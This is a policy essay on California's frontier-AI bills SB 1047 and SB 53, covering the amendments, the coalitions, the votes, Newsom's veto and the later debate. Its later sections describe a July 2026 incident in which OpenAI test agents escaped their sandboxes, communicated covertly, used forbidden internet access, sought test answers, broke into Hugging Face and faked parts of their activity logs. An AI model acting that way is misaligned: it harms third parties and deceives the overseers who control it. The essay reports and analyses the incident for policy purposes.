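The most important change of wording was from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The earlier text required developers to provide reasonable assurance that a model would not create unreasonable risks, which sounds close to a guarantee about a machine that nobody fully understands. The new text required them to take the care a reasonable person would take in their position. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that negligence law already required this of AI developers, so the bill mostly clarified what reasonable care meant for frontier models.

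One amendment made the bill stricter. The original bill would have required developers to send their protocols and audit reports to the Frontier Model Division. With the division removed from the bill, developers would have had to publish redacted versions instead, according to the campaign's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

The amendments won over few opponents. On 19 August the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked Wiener for the added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems" with how the bill worked. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, and Anthropic was the only major developer that clearly moved toward supporting it.

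### What Anthropic actually said

Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047 show its position more clearly than accounts that describe it as a supporter, an opponent or indecisive. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if the committee made all the changes Anthropic proposed.

Anthropic wanted to replace rules with deterrence. Each developer would have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not decide what went into it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic argued that a court wouldn't blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans because the maker can't prevent them, whereas a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help. It also argued that nobody yet knew enough to write good rules. Its own leaders had spent months on the company's safety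 framework and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

That last point is persuasive, since a bad rule can lock in a bad practice. But the threat of damages deters a company only if it expects to survive and be able to pay them. Damages for a catastrophe with mass casualties could exceed everything a developer owns, and beyond that point a greater harm doesn't increase what the developer stands to lose. This is a reason to check some things beforehand.

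On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and the one it had suggested. The final text bears this out:

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final bill contained |
|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | The division went, but an existing agency got some of its powers, with a new nine-member board to approve its rules |
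| Very limited enforcement before any harm | Civil penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could seek court orders earlier |
| The quality of a protocol should count when a court judges reasonable care | Adopted |
| No rules on uniform pricing of compute and models | Dropped |
| No customer checks by data centres | Kept |
| 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours |
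| No whistleblower rules for contractors | Kept |
| No catch-all category of critical harm | Kept |

Anthropic now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was "not certain of this". It thought companies like itself could manage the burden, and it warned that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away. It stopped short of endorsing the bill and never asked Newsom to sign it. Anthropic was harsher later. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it criticized the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates", although in August 2024 it had described the required protocols as flexible.

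The maker of a documentary about SB 1047 explains the hedging differently. He says many of Anthropic's employees wanted to support the bill, while Amazon, a major investor, disliked the customer checks. Anthropic did ask the committee to delete those checks. It said federal requirements already covered them, but Amazon's objection could also have been a reason.

### The two coalitions

Three organisations sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, had published the 2023 extinction statement. Encode Justice was a youth group that campaigned on AI. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers who couldn't afford to rent one. The final bill provided only for a plan for CalCompute, and only if the legislature appropriated the money.

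Some famous researchers joined them. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Musk supported it although xAI would have had to obey it. His support especially pleased the bill's other supporters because he was not known for favoring government regulation. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it too, and Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred of the union's members. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, observed in *What Comes After SB 1047?* that these actors knew little about catastrophic risk and that some dismissed it. He thought they simply disliked AI. If so, their support was politically useful but weak evidence that the bill was well designed.

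Among the bill's opponents, Meta objected that it would make California unfavourable to AI development, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. OpenAI's position was partly consistent with Altman's 2023 proposal to the US Senate, which also called for national regulation but included licensing, a stricter measure than anything in SB 1047. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the requirements were premature and duplicated federal efforts. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that his bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead.

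Three of the largest AI companies were now lobbying against the bill. This makes it hard to believe the earlier claim by many opponents that the bill was a plot by the largest companies to burden their smaller rivals.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose work helped start the current wave of AI, had more influence with politicians. She argued in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI. Members of Congress cited her, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, who represented San Francisco. The documentary maker thinks the argument began with Andreessen Horowitz and passed through Li to other members of Congress and then to Pelosi. He also found it extraordinary that Pelosi would publicly oppose a bill by a state legislator from her own party and city. Supporters complained that few people who quoted Li mentioned that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her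 start-up. They were right to want this disclosed, though the investment doesn't make Li's argument wrong.

Li's argument about the kill switch was wrong, at least about the final bill, because the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. Open-source developers had a better objection. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, but SB 1047 would still have required it to take reasonable care to prevent modified copies from causing a catastrophe. Since nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable, Meta might have stopped publishing its largest models. Start-ups that spent far less than $100 million had no duties under the bill, but they could have lost a free supply of models to build on. The documentary maker, who sympathised with the bill, met many founders who were sincerely worried about this.

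A developer ought to hesitate before giving everyone a permanent copy of a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. For any other model, the hesitation would have done harm and no good. In 2024 there was no good public evidence that any model was that dangerous, but the bill's supporters were worried about the next few years.

### The votes and the polls

Accounts differ on the Assembly vote count. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), the official record, gives 48 to 16 on 28 August. That evening Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9, which may have been a partial count, since 41 is the smallest majority in a chamber of 80. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 49 to 15.

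The Senate voted 32 to 1 for an earlier version of the bill on 21 May and 30 to 9 to accept the Assembly's changes on 29 August, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, FastDemocracy's copy of the bill's history. Opposition grew even as the bill became milder, probably because the industry's campaign intensified only that summer.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The Senate had the votes, but the Assembly was six short. Some who voted no were not opposed to regulating AI. One of them, Jacqui Irwin, wrote a bill requiring developers to publish information about their training data, and Newsom signed it.

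Both sides claimed public support. Opponents released a poll that made SB 1047 look unpopular, but its question primed people against the bill by mentioning new bureaucracy and harm to innovation. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, had found 59% in support and 20% against, but opponents distrusted its wording too. The institute then wrote a new question with Ball that presented the arguments for and against in random order. In the new poll, 62% supported the bill, including a majority of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. Support's lead fell only from 39 points to 37, so the institute's earlier wording can't have distorted the answers much.

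A third result from the joint poll was a little less favourable. Asked whose arguments they agreed with more, people chose the sponsors' side by 54% to 28%. Most voters had probably never thought about the bill before the pollster described it. They liked the idea, but Newsom presumably knew that few would remember at the next election whether he had signed it.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. He made several arguments in his veto message, and supporters of the bill answered most of them within days. The bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander wrote two of the fullest replies. Both had wanted the bill to pass, and Alexander relied partly on anonymous sources in the campaign.

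Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might become just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Mowshowitz and Alexander didn't believe him. Less than two weeks earlier, Newsom had publicly worried about the bill's chilling effect on the industry, and a bill that also covered small models would have had a much larger one. Alexander doubted that anyone wanted to reject SB 1047 for being too narrow. Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, which is hard to reconcile with his objection that the bill didn't cover smaller models.

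They were right to be suspicious, but Newsom's factual claim was reasonable. Companies were already training small models to imitate large ones. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the $100 million floor would still have exempted cheaper models, however capable they were. This was a good argument for removing the floor later, but a poor one for having no rules for the largest models in the meantime, unless a false sense of security would have been worse than no law. Newsom gave no reason to think it would have been.

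He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. France, Germany and Italy had made the same argument about the AI Act a year earlier. Mowshowitz answered that SB 1047 didn't restrict functions. Once a developer had taken reasonable care over a model, a shop that used it to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under the bill. Alexander added that rules about uses can't stop the misuse the bill was meant to prevent, because a terrorist group that adapts a model to make weapons won't comply with California regulations.

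Newsom's critics had the stronger argument on this point. Regulating uses makes sense for hiring software, where the employer can check the results and a court can punish discrimination. It makes little sense for help with biological weapons, because nobody uses a model lawfully for that and the developer is the last law-abiding company that can prevent it. Newsom was right only that the bill would have made developers pay for tests and audits even if all their customers used the models harmlessly.

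Newsom's third argument was that any solution should be "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Anthropic had made a more precise version of this argument in July, when it said that best practices in AI safety were still being researched. But the bill would have produced much of the evidence Newsom wanted by requiring developers to keep detailed test results and publish audits. He seemed to think that officials must collect evidence before they regulate, although the companies had most of it and no law made them share it.

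Newsom rejected two arguments that his allies had used, that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in regulating threats to national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also wanted safety protocols, guardrails before any disaster and severe consequences for bad actors. Mowshowitz pointed out that SB 1047 would mainly have required the largest developers to write and follow safety protocols.

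That day Newsom announced that Li and two other academics, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, would help him develop something better. Alexander compared this to O.J. Simpson's promise to find the real killer, but Ball took it seriously. Newsom had, by his own count, signed 17 other AI bills that session, and Ball correctly expected him to regulate more. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 also applies only to frontier developers, which suggests that Mowshowitz and Alexander were right that SB 1047's exclusion of small models was not Newsom's real objection.

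### The first post-mortems

Ball thought the bill tried to do too much. It combined liability, customer checks, an auditing industry with its own regulator, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster, and he believed the public had seriously debated only the first. He suggested splitting it into smaller bills, and thought people could agree on sensible rules for audits, whistleblowers or transparency if they considered them one at a time. In August, Anthropic had similarly blamed some of the opposition on the sponsors' failure to cut unnecessary burdens until very late.

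The criticism that SB 1047 bundled separable provisions is partly right. The computing cluster had nothing to do with catastrophes, and a separate bill could have handled the customer checks. But some of the other provisions depended on each other. Without an auditor or a whistleblower, nobody outside a company can tell whether it follows its protocol, and courts were supposed to consider the protocol's quality when deciding who was liable.

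Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, also blamed unfamiliar legal language and unnecessary provisions, such as the early penalties for perjury. But they wanted future laws to keep the bill's basic approach, which let companies design their own precautions but required them to disclose and check those precautions. They thought both sides had talked as if liability would be new, although developers could already be sued for carelessness. In their view, the useful question was what reasonable care should mean in practice, and independent audits could help answer it. They asked opponents to state how likely and how severe they expected the harms of AI to be, and supporters how much development they were prepared to restrict.

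The campaigners who spoke to Alexander had a simpler explanation: the other side had better connections. Ron Conway, an investor who apparently lobbied against the bill, had helped organise the technology industry against a 2021 attempt to remove Newsom from office and had given $200,000 to oppose it. Other wealthy opponents had spent decades building influence, while the AI safety movement was new to politics. None of this proves why Newsom vetoed the bill, since a governor can listen to a donor because he agrees with him.

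Still, the campaigners' explanation, unlike Ball's, accounts for Newsom vetoing the bill even after Wiener had removed many of the unpopular provisions in August. Newsom didn't complain about most of those that remained. The documentary maker's interviews also suggest that some opponents would still have opposed the bill without its unpopular provisions. One interviewee wanted to regulate applications instead of models, while Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thought the bill too weak and wanted developers to be liable even when they had been careful.

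Mowshowitz tried to estimate the bill's economic effect from share prices. On 17 September, after Newsom's remark about a chilling effect, the chance of his signing fell from 46% to 20% on the prediction market Polymarket. Shares in Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Meta barely moved then or after the veto. This is good evidence that investors didn't expect SB 1047 to cripple the industry. It can't rule out smaller costs, since a 0.1% change in the value of a $3 trillion company is $3 billion but too small to distinguish from ordinary daily trading. The start-ups that were supposed to suffer most had no public share price.

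### Policy, place and governor

The people behind SB 1047 made at least three different judgments, and they could have been right about some but not others, so the veto alone does not show that the bill was a mistake.

By late August 2024, SB 1047 was a fairly moderate bill. Most of the leading developers had promised at Seoul to publish frameworks much like the protocols it required, and Anthropic, which would have had to comply, considered the burden manageable. The bill's faults were also visible at the time. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents might distract engineers during an emergency, and its catch-all category of harm was vague. The text on fine-tuning also seems to contain a drafting error. Read literally, its list of derivative models omits copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which are the ones a criminal could most easily afford. These faults called for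 amendments, but given what people knew then, the bill still looked better than no law.

The second judgment was to try this in a state, and in 2024. The Chamber's complaint that the bill duplicated federal efforts was weak, because there was still no federal law to duplicate, and Anthropic told Newsom that it doubted Congress would act in time. A state has less expertise in weapons and espionage than the federal government, but the bill addressed this by tying the agency's audit rules and guidance to federal standards. Companies might have faced conflicting rules if other states had copied the bill badly. That risk was real but distant, and Congress could have removed it by passing its own law.

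The sponsors were in a weaker position with the governor. They knew that he had close ties to the technology industry and presidential ambitions, and that the Assembly might not have the votes to override him. They could not have known in August what he would write in his veto message. Until his public warning in mid-September, the prediction market odds were close to even. Ball thought the veto was obvious after the warning, which is probably true, but by then it was too late to help Wiener because the legislature could no longer change the bill.

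A narrower bill would have been the better choice if its higher chance of being signed outweighed the good it gave up. Suppose the full bill had a 46% chance of being signed. A bill that would have done half as much good would have needed a 92% chance to be worth as much, and one that would have done three-quarters as much good would have needed about 61%. Dropping the customer checks and the computing cluster would have reduced safety only a little, so by this calculation a modest improvement in the odds would have justified it.

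But in his message, Newsom objected to singling out large models, not to either of those provisions. That was the one thing the sponsors couldn't give up without writing a different bill. One of their supporters pointed out after the veto that Newsom could have raised this objection with Wiener's office at any time in the previous seven months.

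## After the veto: SB 53, the 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the revived proposals

The working group that Newsom convened after the veto published its report in June 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the group recommended starting with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) sets out the reasoning. Companies know the most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. Lawmakers can then use the evidence to write better rules. Tino Cuéllar, one of the academics Newsom had asked for help, is among Ziosi's twelve co-writers, so the paper is partly defending his own idea. Still, the reasoning does answer Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis.

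Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and he rebuilt it around the report. That summer the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a requirement for yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Both majorities were large enough to override a veto, unlike SB 1047's majority in the Assembly. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

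### The two texts compared

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the text of both bills, under the titles *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of training compute | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
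| Companies covered | Anyone who trains such a model | Anyone who trains such a model, but most duties and all fines apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety document | A protocol that must meet a standard of reasonable care | A framework on topics the law lists, which the company must publish and follow |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
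| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Use inside the company | Risk assessment first, except for training and testing | Regular summaries of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
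| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, plus possible damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Customer checks by data centres | Required | Not required |
| Changing the compute threshold | A state agency, every year from 2027 | The legislature, on yearly advice from a state department |

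SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 in most rows, but not all. It has no $100 million minimum training cost, so it can cover a cheaper model that used enough compute. The state can also fine a company for breaking its own framework even if no one has been harmed, whereas civil penalties under SB 1047 required harm or an imminent threat.

The fines are small. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the state can fine. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* also notes that SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for what others do with their models. People can still sue a careless developer under ordinary law, but SB 1047 would have specified what courts should consider when deciding whether the developer had been careful.

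Critics were angriest about the whistleblower terms. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Wiener accepted the amendments while bargaining with the industry in the final weeks, and that they excluded thousands of junior staff, freelancers and outside partners from the protections.

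The word "illusion" is a little too strong, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place. An engineer outside the safety team can still report that the company is breaking SB 53, but lacks the protection SB 1047 would have given for reporting a serious danger when the company has broken no law. That gap matters because SB 53 has so few requirements that many dangers could violate none of them.

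### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned down. Each agent was meant to work alone on an isolated computer, but many found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet, and some searched other companies' systems for the test answers. About 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, Mission Local reported. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) says the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and the agents got into five customer datasets. The agents gained nothing from the attack because OpenAI's scoring didn't check for what they were trying to prove.

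The dates matter for judging either law. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these:

- Late May: An internal team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- 5 July: After an outage, staff open a security investigation. They close some of the gaps and restart the tests, because the leaders in charge don't realise that the agents have been communicating.
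- 11 July: Agents break into Hugging Face's servers.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the break-in.
- 19 July: An alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents, and they begin stopping the tests.
- 21 July: OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible.

Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. But according to Mission Local, OpenAI asked them not to examine whether its safeguards and response were adequate, and they agreed. The public therefore knows much more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's managers knew in June.

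### Why SB 53 did not require a report

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, or steals or changes them, and this causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt.
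2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law uses that term for more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Nothing suggests losses on that scale.
3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury. OpenAI did lose control, but again nobody was hurt.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

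The first three clearly don't apply, but the fourth is harder to rule out than Snow's answer suggests. METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI ran. But the law's wording excludes only tests meant to provoke deception, and this test was meant to measure hacking.

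An official who wanted a report could reasonably have argued that the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" and said it was evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. Against this, the state can say that the agents were only trying to get test answers and did little damage.

A report would have added little by then. Fifteen days from 19 July is 3 August, almost two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

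### The same incident under SB 1047

SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request and the critical failure of technical controls, both of which happened. The definition didn't require an injury or exempt tests. The incident did have to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the break-in only revealed an existing risk. That argument seems weak, because hundreds of agents were loose on the internet with stolen passwords.

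If OpenAI had counted its 72 hours from 19 July, the attorney general would have heard on 22 July, a day after everyone else. But the 72 hours would have started as soon as the company knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If what the internal team saw in late May was enough, the report would have been due about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI could reply that nobody in charge understood those signs. Still, a deadline that the attorney general can enforce gives people a reason to work out what strange signs mean.

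The bill would also have required OpenAI to be able to shut its models down. This would hardly have helped, since staff began stopping the tests on the day of the alert. The problem was that the alert came nearly eight weeks after the first signs. As part of the same duty, developers would have had to write down in detail when they would order a shutdown, which might have helped more. If OpenAI had listed unauthorised internet access, its staff should have stopped the tests in May, but the company would have decided for itself what to list.

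An audit would have had the best chance of preventing the break-in, because an outsider checking how OpenAI supervised its tests might have found the gaps. The company would also have had to publish the findings, with secrets removed. But the yearly audits would have begun in January 2026, so OpenAI's first one might not have finished by July, and the state's binding rules for auditors weren't due until 2027.

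Another weakness of SB 1047 was that its strictest rule, against using a model that poses an unreasonable risk, didn't apply to training or "reasonable evaluation", and the agents escaped during an evaluation. The attorney general could have argued that a test with such poor isolation wasn't reasonable, or that OpenAI had neglected its general duty of care, which began before training. Either argument might have led to a large penalty, and the fear of one might have made OpenAI more careful. The bill would probably have produced a report and perhaps a penalty, but more likely than not, it wouldn't have stopped the break-in.

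### Was Wiener right?

In July, Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In September, he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong."

He has a good case about the danger. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" in a letter to Newsom, and others called them science fiction. Less than two years after the veto, AI agents attacked a company without being told to. SB 1047 had named both cyberattacks and models acting with little human oversight. He is probably also right that the bill would have covered the incident, provided the model was large enough.

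SB 1047 seems less likely to have made a large difference by July 2026. Its audits and main penalties would have started on 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect, and most of its other duties would have started a year earlier. These dates cast doubt on a former OpenAI employee's estimate, given to Mission Local, that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. The estimate looks fairer for audits, since California still doesn't require frontier developers to have them. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored both bills, made the more careful claim that the state could have started work on mandatory audits.

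Two of the eight members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they didn't regret their opposition. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the kind of training he blames for the incident. A federal rule would be better than a state one, but two years after the veto there was still no general federal law on AI, so his argument is now a weaker reason to reject a state bill.

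Newsom's office gave a better reply when it said that SB 53 was designed to be updated. New York and Illinois have also adopted similar frameworks, and they might not have copied the vetoed bill, which had bitterly divided the industry. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A law that spreads easily because it requires little isn't obviously better than a stricter law in one state, especially the state where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

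### What California did next

On 21 August, OpenAI, which had opposed both bills, published its request to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major developer to ask for changes. As Constantin reported, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information.

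That definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in. It probably wouldn't cover the German website that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board, unless they also put confidential information at risk there. It also doesn't seem to cover agents that take over part of OpenAI's own network, as these agents did in July, if they never reach anyone else. Officials would then hear about an escape only when it threatened a third party, though it would be best for them to hear earlier.

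In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans because of the rogue AI incidents, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist. This was a considerable change for a governor who had worried about chilling the industry. But only a law can give the state new powers to fine companies or make them liable, and the next governor can withdraw the order after taking office in January 2027.

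California also enacted AB 1405 and SB 813 that autumn, creating a state-recognised system for auditing AI, with independent organisations to verify it (WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026)). The system addresses the shortage of auditors that had led the Assembly committee to suggest waiting until 2030, but it doesn't restore SB 1047's yearly audits of frontier developers.

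On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

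Bonta relies on the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which supports the critics who said in 2024 that developers were already answerable for carelessness. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and the penalties may not be large. The unfair competition law allows $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. A different way of counting violations might produce a far larger sum, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. He is also seeking court orders, which could matter more than the money.

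According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, although the company had made only 27 of these cases public. If that is true, voluntary disclosure left out about two-thirds of the cases. SB 1047 wouldn't have required OpenAI to report every case, since some may have been trivial. But SB 53 let the company decide which cases to disclose, at least until the state issued a subpoena.

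### Models below the threshold

Both laws miss some models that advance the frontier, a problem that neither Wiener nor OpenAI emphasised. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which the company published on 4 December 2026, that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Those models fall outside SB 53 and would have fallen outside SB 1047.

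Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations. The EU's stricter rules apply, because their threshold is 10^25, but SB 53 doesn't. If the company then uses another 3 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and SB 53 applies. SB 1047 was less clear about whether such later training counted towards the original model's total.

SB 53's requirements for a framework, model reports and incident reports apply to frontier models as the law defines them, so training one model above the compute threshold doesn't bring a company's smaller models under them. The law encourages, but doesn't require, companies to report incidents involving smaller models.

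This also makes it less certain how the two laws compare on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI described the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but did not disclose its training compute. If it was below 10^26 operations, neither law would have required anything, however one reads their definitions of an incident.

Newsom warned in his veto message that cheaper models might become as dangerous as the most expensive ones. If models below the compute threshold can advance the frontier, he was right to doubt that compute would remain a reliable way to identify dangerous models. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, had the same threshold.

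Under SB 1047, a state agency could have lowered the compute threshold from 2027 without a new law, but the $100 million floor would have remained. At a hypothetical price of $1 per 10^18 operations, the model in the example would have cost $80 million before its reinforcement learning, so no change to the compute threshold could have made the bill cover it. SB 53 has no such floor, but only the legislature can change its threshold. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The simplest fix would be to lower the threshold to the EU's 10^25 and keep the revenue test, which already exempts small companies from most of the duties. It might be better to cover the most capable models of every large developer, however much compute they used, but that would require a way to measure capability.

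### Did SB 1047 cause the backlash?

Some people blame SB 1047 for provoking the industry into spending heavily on elections and trying to override state AI laws, and the order of events is consistent with that. In the summer of 2025 Congress considered putting a moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, but removed it before the Senate passed the bill (MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025)). That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group that started with more than $100 million to spend on elections, and Meta set up its own group for California.

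The attempts to override state AI laws continued that autumn. In November, 36 state attorneys general opposed a similar provision in a defence bill (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)). Trump issued his order against them in December.

There is some evidence that the fight over SB 1047 contributed to the creation of Leading the Future. Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway both backed the group. Andreessen Horowitz had fought the bill, and apparently Conway had too. The group's first target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier safety bill. If its backers had cared only about the general burden of state rules, a legislator who wrote a law on hiring software would have been as good a target. They had already seen a state as large as California come within the governor's signature of regulating frontier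 models.

But the donors had other reasons to act. MultiState was tracking 1,071 AI bills across all 50 states in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to fraud, while the bill Newsom had vetoed was no longer a threat. Trump's election gave opponents of regulation an ally in the White House. Andreessen Horowitz had also helped pay for a similar campaign on cryptocurrency in the 2024 elections, so it didn't need the fight over Wiener's bill to learn the method. That fight probably helped opponents organise and choose their targets, but some version of the backlash would likely have come without it. Donors' private discussions from late 2024 would be better evidence than the order of events, but nobody has published them.

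The backlash also put Newsom in an odd position. In December 2025, *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (California Governor's Office, 2025) defended the state's right to guide frontier AI, citing SB 53 among its examples. Two months later, Wiener said SB 53 would make a good national standard (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

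In November 2026 he won the election to succeed Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047. AI was one issue among many in that race, so his victory doesn't prove that voters wanted the bill, but it suggests that writing it hadn't ruined his political career. By September, even employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to support him.
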